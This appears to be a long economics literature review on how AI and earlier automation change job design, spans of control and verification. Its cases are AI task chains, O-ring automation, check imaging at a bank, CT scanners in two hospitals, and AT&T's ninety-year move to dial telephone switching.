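In the short run, as Demirer and colleagues define it, the firm takes its jobs and wages as given and chooses only where to use AI. Even then, steady progress in AI can produce sudden changes. In their two-step example, AI quality has a maximum of 1, and one step is much harder for AI than the other. Below a quality of 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 units of time. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easier step, a person checks it, and the total time falls slowly to about 10. Above 0.92, the firm chains both steps, and the total falls to 4 as quality reaches 1, a larger saving than over the whole range from 0.5 to 0.92.

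The paper calls the quality levels at which the best arrangement changes *reorganization thresholds*. Two firms that use the same AI but whose steps differ slightly could cross these thresholds years apart. At the second threshold in the example, the person stops both doing the harder step by hand and seeing its result.

In the long run the firm can also redraw its jobs. The model assumes that a job's wage rises with the total skill it requires, and the firm pays that wage for every hour, including hours spent on the easy parts. This favors narrow jobs. But whenever work passes from one worker to the next, somebody has to explain what has been done so far, and this *hand-off* time favors broad ones:

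cost of a job = total skill × (working time + hand-off time)

A cleaner would cost less per minute than a professor, but professors wipe their own boards because finding a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would take them longer than wiping the board.

In the paper's example, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing the work to another worker takes 3 units of time after the first task and half a unit after the second. Giving each task to a different worker costs 18.5, and giving all three to one worker costs 30. The cheapest option, at 18, is to give the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another.

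In this example, AI can favor either broader or narrower jobs. If AI does the first task and leaves a check that requires a skill of only 1, the worker who waits through the long hand-off becomes cheap to employ, and three separate jobs are the best design (10.5 against 11). If AI instead shrinks the third task to a tenth of a unit of both skill and time, one broad job is best (12.7 against 14). Demirer and colleagues therefore say that whether AI makes jobs broader or narrower depends on how much skill and time it removes from the work, compared with how much coordination remains.

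In the long-run model, a chain of steps requires only the skill to check the last one. Under this model, Ford would hire a clerk who can judge a payment proposal and pay nothing for the ability to investigate a mismatch. Xu and colleagues assume that this clerk could not do the checking at all. The two papers therefore disagree about whether the people who check AI can be less skilled than the people it replaced, and each answer follows from the paper's assumptions.

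### Evidence of chains

Demirer and colleagues tested the short-run part of the model but could not test the long-run part, because firms have not had enough time to redesign jobs around AI. They took the tasks in each occupation from O*NET, the US government's occupational database. To see which tasks people already hand to AI, they used data from Anthropic, which had matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks.

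O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model put them in order. They also used a catalog of 525 business process groups whose steps practitioners had already ordered. The catalog's weakness is that the researchers had to borrow AI-use labels from the most similar O*NET tasks, and only 4% of its steps ended up marked as done by AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

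The model predicts that steps done with AI will sit next to each other. In both datasets, they did so more often than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. The chains of AI steps were short, though, averaging 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the process catalog.

A step should also be more likely to involve AI if its neighbors do. In O*NET, a step with an AI-using neighbor on either side was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when the researchers compared only similar occupations or similar kinds of work, which suggests that part of the original pattern arose because some occupations use more AI overall. After these adjustments, AI use two steps away made no clear difference.

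Finally, occupations or processes whose AI-friendly steps are scattered should use less AI than those where they are bunched together. This held in the process catalog but did not show up clearly in O*NET. Demirer and colleagues plausibly suggest that the language model's ordering may be too rough to reveal the pattern, but the pattern could also be specific to the kinds of operational work the catalog covers.

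These results are all correlations. They support the idea that AI use comes in runs, but they do not establish that people check only the end of a run, because the Claude data cannot show whether a person checked each step.

### When every task has to go right

Some jobs are worth little unless every part of them goes well. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this an O-ring technology, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer introduced the concept in 1993. Demirer and colleagues apply the same logic by multiplying the success rates of the steps in a chain.

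Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the O-ring model to one worker's time. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the product's quality is the qualities of those tasks multiplied together. Suppose the worker has six hours for three tasks and can do each at a quality of 0.6 in two hours or 0.8 in three. Without a machine, the worker spends two hours on each task, and the product's quality is 0.22 (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If a machine takes over one task at the same quality of 0.6, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and the product's quality rises to 0.38 (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even a machine with a quality of 0.4 would raise it to 0.26 (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8).

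Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so firms may have to adopt machines for several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly. Workers can also earn more after partial automation, because the tasks they keep become the bottleneck. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, the widely used indices that add up each task's exposure to AI will overstate how many people lose work.

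O-ring automation and AI chains both produce sudden changes, but they differ in how the time saved by machines is used. In the chain model it lowers the firm's costs, while in the O-ring model the worker uses it to do the remaining tasks better. If checking the machine is one of those tasks, the firm in the O-ring model has a reason to spend more time on it than before. If the firm cuts staff instead, it loses the improvement in the remaining tasks.

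Side by side, the models give these predictions:

| Model | Job breadth | Span of control | Timing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | No general prediction | No prediction | Many changes together, perhaps after a long wait | Left out |
| Trammell | People keep some automatable tasks for practice | No prediction | Little gain until AI can do most of a cluster | Left out |
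| Garicano's hierarchy | Workers decide more if knowledge gets cheaper, less if communication does | Wider in both examples above | No delay | None, because people know when they are stuck |
| Ide and Talamàs | People move to harder or more routine work, depending on how good AI is | Wider as agents solve more alone | No delay | None, because agents pass up what they cannot solve |
| Xu and colleagues | Workers need more knowledge if AI does their tasks, less if it assists them | Narrower, then wider | Changes direction as AI improves | Necessary, and requires expertise |
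| Farach | No prediction | Wider, up to a limit | Gradual | Decisions that need a person set the limit |
| Demirer and colleagues | Broader or narrower | No prediction | Sudden, at quality thresholds | One check per chain, which never misses an error |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Fewer tasks, with more time for each | No prediction | Several tasks at once | More time for it, if it is one of the worker's remaining tasks |

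## Check processing at one bank and other workplace studies

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a new technology can make jobs either broader or narrower. At the bank where Autor and colleagues studied check imaging, managers broadened jobs in one department while narrowing them in another, on a different floor of the same building. The economists call the bank "Cabot Bank", a pseudonym for one of the 20 largest banks in the United States.

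The deposit department, downstairs, processed the 2.8 million checks that came in each day from branches and cash machines. About 3% needed individual attention, for example because the account was overdrawn or the customer had asked to stop payment, and these went upstairs to the exceptions department. Employees with more than 20 years in the two departments told the researchers that the technology and the jobs had barely changed for decades until the 1990s, so the changes of that decade are fairly easy to trace to what the bank did then.

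In 1994 the bank began to install cameras that photographed each check as it went through the sorting machine and software that read the amount from the picture. Any number of authorized employees could then look at a check's image at once, without needing the paper check.

### Deposits: one job becomes three

Before imaging, the main job downstairs was proof machine operator. When a retailer such as K-Mart sent in several hundred checks with a deposit slip, the operator removed the staples, turned the checks to face the same way, keyed in each amount, and compared the total with the slip. If the totals differed, the same operator looked for the reason, which could be a keying error, a mistake at the retailer, or a check lost on the way.

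Autor and colleagues suspect that one person did all of this because passing paper between desks was expensive. Imaging made the hand-offs cheap, and the bank took the equipment vendor's advice to split the job according to a standard template. The computer took over the clearly written amounts and three kinds of worker did the rest:

| Remaining work | Job in 1998 | Hourly pay | Staff per million checks |
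|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staples and turn checks the right way | Check preparer | $9.51 | 16 |
| Key in amounts the software could not read | Keyer | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy | 15 |
| Find out why a deposit does not add up | Image balancer | $11.00 | 22 |

In 1988 the bank needed 67 proof machine operators per million checks and paid them $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars. By 1998 it needed 53 people per million checks. It laid off nobody, because it had bought other banks and its check volume had almost tripled, so the department grew from 67 people to 148.

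Before bonuses, average pay across the three new jobs works out to about $10.27 an hour, so it hardly changed, but pay differences between workers grew. Preparers earned about 5% less than the old operators and balancers about 10% more, while the fastest keyers made $13.50 an hour with their bonuses.

By 1999 the software read the amount on about 57% of checks. For the rest, a fast keyer looked at the numerals and passed any unclear images to a slower keyer, who compared the numerals with the amount written in words.

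The software could misread an amount or reject a check it had read correctly. A rejected check took only a keyer's time. A misread one cost more, because an employee or a customer had to notice the error and somebody then had to trace and correct it. The bank adjusted the software to minimize the total cost of processing. A stricter setting would have sent more checks to the keyers and let fewer misreadings through, so the 57% reflects a management decision about errors as well as the software's ability.

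Error checking therefore became a specialty. The computer compared each multi-check deposit with its slip, and an image balancer investigated any difference. Image balancing was the largest of the three jobs, with 22 of the 53 people. The bank recruited balancers from the old proof machine operators, who had already shown that they could solve such problems, and gave them 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced balancer. Most made the switch. But preparers and keyers no longer balanced deposits, so their jobs did not prepare them to become balancers. The study ended too soon to show whether the bank later had trouble finding balancers.

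State rules let customers demand their canceled checks back, and two thirds of Cabot's customers did. Federal Reserve rules required the bank to return other banks' paper checks to them. Because of these rules, the bank employed people to package paper whose contents were already on its computers. No such rule required the keyers to work in the building, and another bank, Sun Trust, was already sending images from many sites to a keying center near Atlanta.

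### Exceptions: many jobs become one

Upstairs, 650 people handled 65,000 exceptions a day. A manager estimated that about 65% of the staff dealt with overdrafts, 15% with stop-payment orders and 15% with signatures on large checks. The rest, about 30 people, moved boxes of checks from one group to another. Turnover was 30% a year, and one manager recalled that "people checked their brains at the door."

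Dividing the work this way produced errors that no clerk could see. A customer short of cash might write several checks and then stop them, which could set off both an overdraft case and a stop-payment case. The bank could then charge the customer two fees, one by mistake. If the customer complained at a branch, the branch staff had no single person upstairs to call.

The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs." Managers held focus groups with the clerks, who agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer account instead of by type of problem, so that one person would handle every exception on a given account. The bank accepted the plan and gave each clerk 80 hours of training.

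The bank had designed the new jobs with imaging in mind but introduced them before the images were available upstairs. By the end of 1995, the reorganization had cut the staff needed for the same work by 18%, from 650 to 530, which surprised the managers. A year after imaging arrived, it had cut the remaining staff by another 11%, to 470.

Since the bank eliminated 120 of the 180 positions before it introduced imaging, Autor and colleagues credit the reorganization with about two thirds of the productivity gain. That split depends partly on which change came first. If imaging had come first, it would have saved the old specialized clerks a lot of searching too, and the reorganization might have eliminated fewer positions. Still, the bank eliminated the first 120 while clerks were working with paper checks in boxes, so the new job design raised productivity without imaging.

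Upstairs, the bank redesigned jobs before it introduced imaging, so anyone who looked only for changes after imaging arrived would miss most of the cut in staff.

Managers said the bank had not reorganized in the 1980s, when the number of checks was already rising, because they had been busy absorbing the banks they had bought. Autor and colleagues add that managers may have found reorganizing compelling only once they knew that imaging would add to the gains. That would fit Milgrom and Roberts' idea of complementary changes, except that here one of the changes was profitable without the other.

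The broader job paid better. Before the change, the 80% of staff in lower-level jobs averaged $10.64 an hour in 1998 dollars, and in 1998 the department averaged $13.50. The first figure may exclude the better-paid fifth of the department, so the comparison may overstate the raise. The share of staff in jobs that called for independent work, initiative or supervising others rose from 20% to 35%, according to Autor and colleagues.

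Managers found computer skills fairly easy to teach, but had more trouble teaching people to "see the whole picture", meaning how the steps and exceptions affected one another. They began asking applicants to describe problems they had solved, and required several supervisors to approve each hire. The new process favored people who had been to college, whom the department had not recruited before. The bank cut 180 positions, almost all of them held by high school graduates, by not replacing people who left.

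In the new design, catching errors was part of every clerk's ordinary work. A clerk who saw a stop-payment order could expect a mistaken overdraft charge on the same account and prevent it. The design gave clerks more of the information and authority that oversight requires, but it also relied more on one person's judgment than the old chain of approvals had. Autor and colleagues give no error rates for either floor, so their study does not show which design caught more mistakes.

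### Why the two floors differed

Easy hand-offs explain the narrow jobs downstairs, but images were just as easy to pass around upstairs, where jobs became broader. Autor and colleagues' explanation is that doing one task upstairs helped a clerk do the others. A clerk who has dealt with a stop-payment order knows something useful about the overdraft that follows, whereas removing staples doesn't help a clerk work out why a deposit is $90 short. Also, a clerk who receives only the image of a check doesn't learn what the last clerk found out about the account.

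Upstairs managers also wanted better customer service and more interesting work. Some other banks installed imaging and kept specialized exceptions jobs, so the technology did not force the choice. The researchers heard about those banks from a Cabot manager and did not study them. They suspected the market would eventually reward the broader jobs but said too little time had passed to know.

The two floors used the same technology under one group of managers, but they differed in their tasks, the regulations, the vendor's role and the part that clerks played in the redesign. The comparison rules out the idea that check imaging leads to one particular kind of job, but it can't show how much each of those differences mattered.

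### Mills and offices in the 1980s

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) had already argued that managers could use the same computer in two ways. According to her website, the book drew on several years of research in offices, factories and other workplaces that had recently moved to computers. A computer *automates* when it does a task in place of a person. It *informates*, a word Zuboff coined, when it also turns the work into information that people can see and share. Check imaging could do both, since the software read the amounts and the images let several people look at the same check.

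In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones pieces together the theory from Zuboff's long, detailed book. A system usually has to automate some of the work before it produces information about that work, so automating and informating are not opposites. Managers then decide whether workers may learn from that information and act on it.

In the paper mills Zuboff visited, operators had judged pulp partly by touch and smell. Once computers controlled the process, they had to rely on data on a screen. Many felt they had lost control and did not trust the data. One said the hardest part was knowing what a number "actually" meant. Zuboff called the ability to reason from such data *intellective skill*. Operators who made no obvious mistake could still get poor results if they did not explore the data or use it to improve the process.

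In the clerical offices, managers and system designers mostly chose to automate. Zuboff reports a productivity gain of 105% in one case. The clerks needed less knowledge and judgment than before, and many saw little chance of making a mistake. But some bankers worried that they were losing touch with the business. One said that with the old manual systems "we had a smell for errors."

Zuboff gives two main reasons why managers preferred to automate. Firms could often justify buying a computer only if it replaced labor, so a plan to teach workers more was hard to defend in a budget. Informating also threatened managers' authority, because operators who understood the data might know more about the process than their bosses.

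Managers who held on to the information did not always understand the work better. Some foremen relied on the "black-and-white" figures in the system and made less effort to find out why workers had behaved as they did. Others altered the data because they did not trust their own managers to interpret it correctly, so a person checking the work from a screen could have plenty of information, some of it false.

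Cabot's upstairs department resembles what Zuboff hoped for, and its downstairs department looks more like the clerical offices she described. But Autor and colleagues explain the downstairs jobs by the lower cost of specializing, and do not mention managers' fear of losing authority. Zuboff's account may still describe many firms. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles that cite her book in nine information systems journals and found that only 33 discussed its ideas in any detail. He adds that nobody had tested the theory as a whole, so it is unclear how often managers automate for the reasons she gives.

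### CT scanners in two hospitals

Cabot's departments did different work, so they could be expected to organize it differently. Stephen Barley's 1986 study is closer to a direct comparison. He observed two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as they began using CT scanners, which use X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Technologists operate the scanners, and doctors called radiologists interpret the images. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) summarizes his observations.

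Suburban's CT staff began with a radiologist and two technologists who had used CT before, plus two technologists who had not. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists without CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists now understood the machine better than the doctors who outranked them, so they taught the doctors without appearing to. The doctors sometimes blamed them for faults in the equipment. The radiologists became anxious and hostile and eventually withdrew to their office, leaving the technologists to make the routine decisions about scanning.

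At Urban, the radiologists started with more expertise than the technologists. The hospital hired an experienced radiologist, paired him with one of its own who had kept up with the research, and transferred in eight technologists skilled in other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders, usually without explaining them, sometimes reversed them, and took over the controls. The technologists saw no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next, and the radiologists concluded that the technologists were not trying to learn.

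After four weeks the radiologists stayed out of the scanning area to encourage the technologists to work independently. The technologists interrupted them in their office instead, and the doctors returned within about two weeks. Technologists gained some discretion only after the hospital moved out the four technologists the doctors considered least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT, who were more willing to ask for help than Suburban's had been. Even then, doctors stayed in the scanning area and kept more of their traditional authority throughout the 37 weeks that Barley observed.

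Barley thought the distribution of expertise between doctors and technologists could help explain the difference. Black and colleagues turned this idea into a simulation, in which a hospital is likely to benefit soonest when expertise in operating the scanner is balanced between the two groups. Because they built the model from Barley's observations, it makes his explanation more precise but does not test it independently.

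The contrast also matters for oversight. Suburban's new radiologists had the authority to correct the technologists but lacked the technologists' skill with the scanner. After the radiologists withdrew, they also saw less of how the technologists produced each scan. Urban's radiologists kept watch, but for months the way they did it discouraged the technologists from learning.

Barley also counted who made the operating decisions during scans, and concluded that they had shifted toward technologists more at Suburban than at Urban. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, reanalyzed the data with different statistical assumptions, including a curve where Barley had fitted a straight line. He found no difference between the departments in how fast decisions shifted or how many phases they went through. This undercuts the measured difference more than Barley's descriptions of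 how people treated one another, but it still weakens a study that researchers often cite as proof that the same machine can produce different organizations.

With only two hospitals, it is also hard to tell whether the staffing or the particular doctors made the difference. A more considerate radiologist at Urban might have changed the outcome. Similarly, a different vice president at Cabot Bank might have kept the specialized clerks. None of these cases can show what happened to jobs across a whole industry.

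## Ninety years of automating telephone switching

Telephone switching allows a wider view, because companies across the United States automated the same task with the same kind of machine at different times. Before automation, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889, allegedly because a competitor's wife was the local operator and was diverting his calls. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones through regional subsidiaries, opened its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on an island off California with about 2,000 residents.

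Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, try to explain why this took ninety years. Several common reasons for delay don't apply to AT&T, which had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and built its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T took 30 years to start partly because so much of its business depended on the operator, and almost 60 more to finish because the machines saved little money in small towns.

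### What depended on the operator

In the 1920 census, 65% of telephone workers with a known occupation were operators. They worked at exchanges, the local offices where subscribers' lines met. One operator answered the caller and usually passed the call to another, who rang the destination. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Others looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls or helped callers with wrong numbers or bad lines.

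As the network grew, operators had to reach more of the switchboard and learn more exchange names. AT&T also worried about running out of recruits. A 1930 internal memo warned that, at the current rate of growth, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years.

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. By 1917 the machines could match operators' speed and accuracy, and AT&T began advising its subsidiaries to install them in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

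But the rest of the telephone business was still set up for an operator to answer. In a large city, a subscriber's number was the name of an exchange followed by four digits. Callers could say the name to an operator, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T assigned letters to the numbers on the dial so that callers could spell out the start of the exchange's name. The company then had to print new directories and give every subscriber a new telephone.

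Exchanges also needed new ways to monitor calls, help callers, and handle emergencies, which had been the operators' job. Some exchanges needed new buildings for the equipment. Because machines replaced wages with a large investment, AT&T had to change its cost accounting, and any change in prices required regulators' approval. For decades, dial exchanges had to connect calls to and from manual ones, so engineers built switchboards that could link the two.

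Customers had to learn to dial. Telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations, and some customers resented having to do the operator's work.

Preparing a single exchange for automation took two to three years, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024). The changeover, called a *cutover*, took a few minutes and usually happened at midnight on a Saturday. Technicians cut the wires out of the manual switchboard and connected them to the machine.

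AT&T therefore did much of the redesign before the machine went into use, as Cabot Bank did in its exceptions department. In any one town, the redesign lag was short or even negative. The ninety years mostly reflect how long the machine took to reach every town.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the links between switching and the rest of the business were a harder problem than the operator's job, which combined switching with timing calls and writing tickets. They say telephone companies managed to separate these tasks and give them to other workers when they installed dial service.

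### The integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task *integral* if every other activity in the firm depends on it. In their model of how one such task can delay automation, a firm carries out several activities, each of which needs its own task plus the integral task. In a telephone company, for example, billing might need someone to write the ticket (its own task) and someone to connect the call (the integral task).

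Automating either task cuts the cost of an activity by a/2. The firm also saves b if people do both tasks or machines do both. An operator who connects a call can easily write the bill, and a machine that connects it could signal a billing machine. If a machine connects the call and a person writes the bill, somebody has to find out who called whom and for how long.

Take a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, and count the cost of an activity as 1 when people do everything but the benefit of matching technologies is left out:

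| What the firm automates | Cost per activity | With a = 0.3, b = 0.2 | Machines needed for five activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − b | 0.80 | 0 |
| Only the integral task | 1 − a/2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Only the other tasks | 1 − a/2 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Everything | 1 − a − b | 0.50 | 6 |

Automating only the integral task raises the cost from 0.80 to 0.85, because the firm saves 0.15 on labor but loses the 0.20 it gained from matching technologies. The firm would lose money even if the machine were free. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.50.

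Full automation pays only if the firm is large enough. Suppose a cost of 1 stands for $100, each machine costs $100,000, and every unit of output takes all five activities. Automating everything then saves $30 per activity, or $150 per unit. The six machines cost $600,000, so the firm has to produce more than 4,000 units over the machines' life to save money. A firm that produces only 2,000 units should keep its operators.

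The firm can escape this problem if its market grows or if machines become cheaper or better. If a rises to 0.5, automating only the integral task costs 0.75, which is less than 0.80, so the firm can start with one machine. AT&T also found a solution that is not in the model. It used switchboards that linked manual and dial exchanges, which made it cheaper to run both technologies at once.

This is the logic of Milgrom and Roberts' complementary changes, except that here all the complementarities involve one task. Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate a or b for AT&T, so the numbers above only illustrate the mechanism. The historical evidence is also less clear-cut than the model. AT&T's early tests failed partly because the machines were not yet good enough, which would have delayed automation even if nothing else had depended on the operator. The company's records show that both problems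 existed, but not how many of the 30 years were due to each.

### What changed in each city

No complete list of cutovers exists, because AT&T's subsidiaries decided on their own when to convert each exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross searched digitized newspapers, reviewed more than 26,000 pages, and added an AT&T list of large cities. They found 688 cities that had a cutover by April 1940. They then used complete US census records from 1910 to 1940 to count each city's telephone workers by occupation.

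Their main analysis covers 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually converted all at once. The researchers compare the change in a city's telephone workforce after its first cutover with the change over the same years in cities without one. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not until March 1939. Lowell's 1930 census figures can therefore help show what might have happened in Lawrence without the switch.

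The comparison would mislead if companies chose cities for cutovers where operators' jobs were about to change anyway. City size was the best predictor of an early cutover, so Feigenbaum and Gross allow trends to differ by city size and by state. With these controls, telephone workforces in the two groups being compared followed similar trends before the cutovers.

The researchers describe the results as a fall of nearly 50% in the number of operators and of 30% in total telephone employment. Their estimates are in logarithms, though, and converting them to ordinary percentages gives smaller figures of about 36% and 23%:

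| Group | Approximate change after a cutover |
|---|---|
| Operators (women) | −36% |
| Electricians (men) | −10% |
| Electrical engineers (men) | +14% |
| Clerks (women) | +11% |
| Managers | +9% |
| Mechanics (men) | +7% |
| Service inspectors | +5% |
| All telephone workers | −23% |

Most of the groups that grew were tiny, so these jobs fell far short of replacing the lost ones. Operators remained the largest group because AT&T still needed them for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. They were also about a year and a half older on average. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that the remaining calls were harder and required more experience.

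The number of workers per manager fell by about 13, in a sample where the average was 22. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the drop to the loss of operators, whose work was the easiest to manage in large groups because one supervisor could watch a whole row of them. Xu and colleagues' model also predicts that spans of control narrow at first when AI takes over workers' tasks. By contrast, studies of information technology have generally found that it widens them.

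The ratio is only a rough measure of the span of control. AT&T's 1917 list of occupations put supervisors and chief operators in the same class as ordinary operators. If the census often did the same, the ratio counts many supervisors as workers and is a poor measure of how many operators each one watched.

The growth in service inspectors matters for oversight. Operators checked calls as they connected them, because they could hear when a call had failed and try again. Machines could not do this, so exchanges needed another way to handle callers' mistakes and mechanical faults. More inspectors would fit that need, much as Cabot Bank made error checking a separate job when it installed check imaging. But the increase is small, and the census does not record what the inspectors did or how many faults they caught.

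### What became of the operators

The new jobs in the telephone companies mostly went to other people. Feigenbaum and Gross show this in a companion study that follows individual operators from one census to the next. Researchers usually trace people by name, but many of these women changed theirs when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used a public genealogy website where users link records of their own ancestors. They followed about 16,000 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,000 from 1930 to 1940, and compared them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhoods.

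Operators whose city had a cutover were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators ten years later. Most operators would have left by then anyway, so the cutover reduced the share who stayed by about a third. Only about 1 percentage point more of them had another job at a telephone company. Cabot Bank, by comparison, recruited its new image balancers from its former proof machine operators.

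Women over 25 lost the most, and were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the cutover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. The typical pay of their occupations was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. This estimate uses what women in each occupation usually earned in 1940, because earlier censuses did not ask about wages, so it misses any pay cut within an occupation.

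Women who had not yet started work did better. Feigenbaum and Gross studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. AT&T hired most of its operators from this group and did not hire Black operators until after 1940. After a cutover, the number of operators from this group fell by 50% to 80%, according to the companion study, but the group's overall employment rate hardly changed. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as secretaries and typists rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8.

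Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross see this as the creation of new work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, but they think some employers may have wanted to hire these women earlier and could not compete with the telephone company. The productivity effect was probably small, since telephone rates often went up when a city switched to dial, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dial service saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

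The estimated change in employment is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to firmly rule out a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. Wages could have risen or fallen by up to 10% without the data showing it. Employment fell after cutovers in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, so the recovery seems to have depended on other employers having money to hire.

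### Why small towns came last

Dial service reached 32% of the Bell System's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last exchanges did not convert to dial until the 1970s. The Depression and a wartime copper shortage held up installations for some years, but they explain only part of the delay.

Feigenbaum and Gross's explanation starts from the number of possible connections between subscribers:

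possible connections = Q × (Q − 1) / 2

Here Q is the number of subscribers. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. If the cost of manual service grows with the number of connections, a machine that cuts this cost saves 100 times as much in the city, which has only ten times as many customers. Small towns had to wait to automate until they grew or the machines improved.

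The pattern of adoption fits this account. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had dial service in at least part of the city, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Cutovers did not come earlier where more young women were already working, which suggests that AT&T was responding to the growth of its own network rather than to a general shortage of workers.

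The formula probably exaggerates the cost of manual service in large cities, because operators connected only the calls people made, not every possible call. Across the industry, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had any dial service. That average could hide rising costs in the biggest cities, where AT&T reported the worst problems, but it does not suggest that manual service was becoming unaffordable everywhere.

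Some small exchanges also had a reason to automate early. A handful of independent companies bought Strowger's system for rural areas, where it was hard to keep an operator on duty all night. Its main advantage for them may have been longer hours of service, which the formula leaves out.

### How far a regulated monopoly generalizes

AT&T faced little competition, and regulators limited the return it could earn on its capital. Such a company has less reason to cut costs, because it may have to pass the savings on to customers. But it can also use expensive equipment to justify higher prices, and newspapers reported telephone companies asking for rate increases to cover the cost of dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore doubt that regulation explains the delay. They also point out that automation took decades in Britain and Australia. Both countries had their first automatic exchange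 in 1912, but Britain closed its last manual one in 1976 and Australia in 1991.

These countries had different regulations, but state-owned postal organizations ran their telephones, so we cannot learn from them how competition would have affected automation. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed it, because each company would have had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. They cite research on cement plants, which were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns when they faced more competition.

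That argument applies to existing firms. A new telephone company could have started with dial service, with no operators, numbering system or billing routine to replace. Thousands of independents entered the business after the original Bell patents expired in 1894, but AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its network, so it is hard to tell whether companies built around dial service would have displaced one built around operators. In a more open industry, new firms might adopt a technology long before existing firms have reorganized.

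Other organizations have also had to change many things to automate one task. When the US Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it needed a new system for identifying taxpayers and moved work from branches to central offices. Shops, which do face competition, installed barcode scanners in the 1970s. To get the full benefit, they needed new inventory software, staff training, and suppliers who would print the codes on their packaging. Neither case had the telephone network's economics, in which machines saved a lot of money in big cities but were hardly worth buying for thousands of small exchanges. So AT&T's need to redesign so much around one task is probably more typical than the ninety years it took.

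## Statistical studies of computers and firm structure

The telephone studies compare cities that nearly all got the same kind of machine from the same company. Other economists have surveyed firms in many industries, which bought different machines for different reasons, to see whether computers generally change who makes decisions and how many managers a firm needs. Many of these studies measure *decentralization*, meaning that people lower in the hierarchy make more decisions.

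### Computers, reorganization and skill

*Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999) combines data on American firms' computer use, work organization and worker skill. Firms that used more computers tended to give line workers broader jobs, decentralize decisions and rely on self-managing teams. Firms with more computers, or with this kind of organization, also tended to have a more skilled workforce.

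The researchers tested for complementarity by checking whether firms that had more of one of these things also used more of the others, and whether the combination raised output by more than the sum of their separate effects. Both tests supported it. The published version, *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), finds that computers, reorganization, and new products and services complement one another, and that computers affected the demand for labor more in firms that had also reorganized.

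These correlations have at least three possible explanations. Firms may reorganize because they bought computers. Firms that have already decentralized may buy computers because their teams can make good use of them. Cabot Bank's exceptions department, for example, reorganized before it had check images. Or an energetic manager may both buy computers and reorganize the firm, and the firm may be more productive because of that manager.

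In *Skill-Biased Organizational Change*, Caroli and Van Reenen (2001) used surveys of British and French workplaces to follow firms for several years after a reorganization, which they point out Bresnahan and colleagues could not do. The British survey asked senior managers whether they had made substantial changes to work organization or working practices in the past three years, not counting changes that involved new equipment. The French survey asked about *delayering*, the removal of one or more levels of management.

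For 378 British workplaces, they then compared reorganizations between 1981 and 1984 with changes in the workforce between 1984 and 1990. For 515 French workplaces, they compared delayering between 1989 and 1992 with workforce changes between 1992 and 1996. They used reorganizations from the earlier period because later staff cuts cannot have caused them. They also measured changes within each workplace, which removes the effect of permanent differences between workplaces. Reorganizations and staff cuts could still have a common cause, since a firm in trouble might reorganize in 1983 and keep laying people off for years.

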